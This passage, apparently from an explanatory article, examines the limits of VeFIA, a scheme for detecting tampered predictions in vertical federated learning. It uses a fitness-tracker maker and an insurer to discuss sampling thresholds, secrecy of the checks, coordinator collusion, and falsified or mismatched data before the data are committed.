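Huang and colleagues summarise these results as a 99.99% probability that VeFIA detects tampering once more than 5.4% of answers are false. The 5.4% threshold is an average over the four datasets, so it is far too high for the tabular data and too low for the images. The tests behind it also gave lower thresholds than those in the table, which are calculated from the exact formula for random sampling. On CIFAR-10, the threshold in the tests was 11.2%, but by the formula, 52 checks would detect tampering at that rate 99.8% of the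 time. Distinguishing that from 99.99% would take thousands of trials.

### When the sampling calculation holds

The tracker maker must not know which answers the insurer will check. Otherwise it could answer those honestly and alter the rest, and even 5,000 checks would find nothing. VeFIA encrypts the selected row numbers, but the protected area has to load the matching records from the tracker maker's own machine. If the tracker maker can see which records the protected area loads before it has to send its answers, the checks are no longer secret. Huang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which exploit indirect clues such as timing or memory use.

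The trusted result also has to be correct. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so an honest party's answer might not match the trusted result exactly, but in the tests every mismatch came from tampering.

A dishonest coordinator would be a bigger problem, because it runs most of the layers in the trusted computation. If it colluded with the tracker maker, it could return a result that matched the false answer. The audit doesn't require the tracker maker to be honest during prediction, but Huang and colleagues still assume that the coordinator won't collude with it, since collusion would ruin the coordinator's business. They suggest using several independent auditors as a future improvement.

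### Correct computation on false data

A successful check shows that the tracker maker ran the agreed model on the data it committed to through the stored hash, but not that those data are true. If the tracker maker doubles David's step count before the protected area computes the hash, every later check will pass.

Huang and colleagues argue that tampering this early is unattractive because the passive party doesn't yet know which records the others will use for training, and because widespread false data would make the model inaccurate, leading the active party to refuse to work with it. This is a good argument against falsifying a large part of the dataset, but it doesn't apply to an employee who wants to help one friend, because a single false record among a million has no visible effect on accuracy.

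The hash also has to exist before the data are needed. VeFIA assumes that the parties align all their records, including those for later predictions, before training starts. But Huang and colleagues' main example is detecting card fraud as each payment happens, and nobody can hash a payment's details before the customer pays. The tracker maker would have to commit to new activity data every day, and each update would give it another chance to enter false values.

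An audit also can't establish that the data belong to the right person. It would expose a replayed embedding if the insurer happened to check that record, because the protected area would compute David's embedding from David's row. But if the tracker maker had stored Farah's activity in David's row, by mistake or on purpose, the two embeddings would match. The same would happen if David had lent his tracker to a fitter friend. The prediction would then be based on someone else's activity, even though the tracker maker was honest, the readings were real and the model ran correctly.
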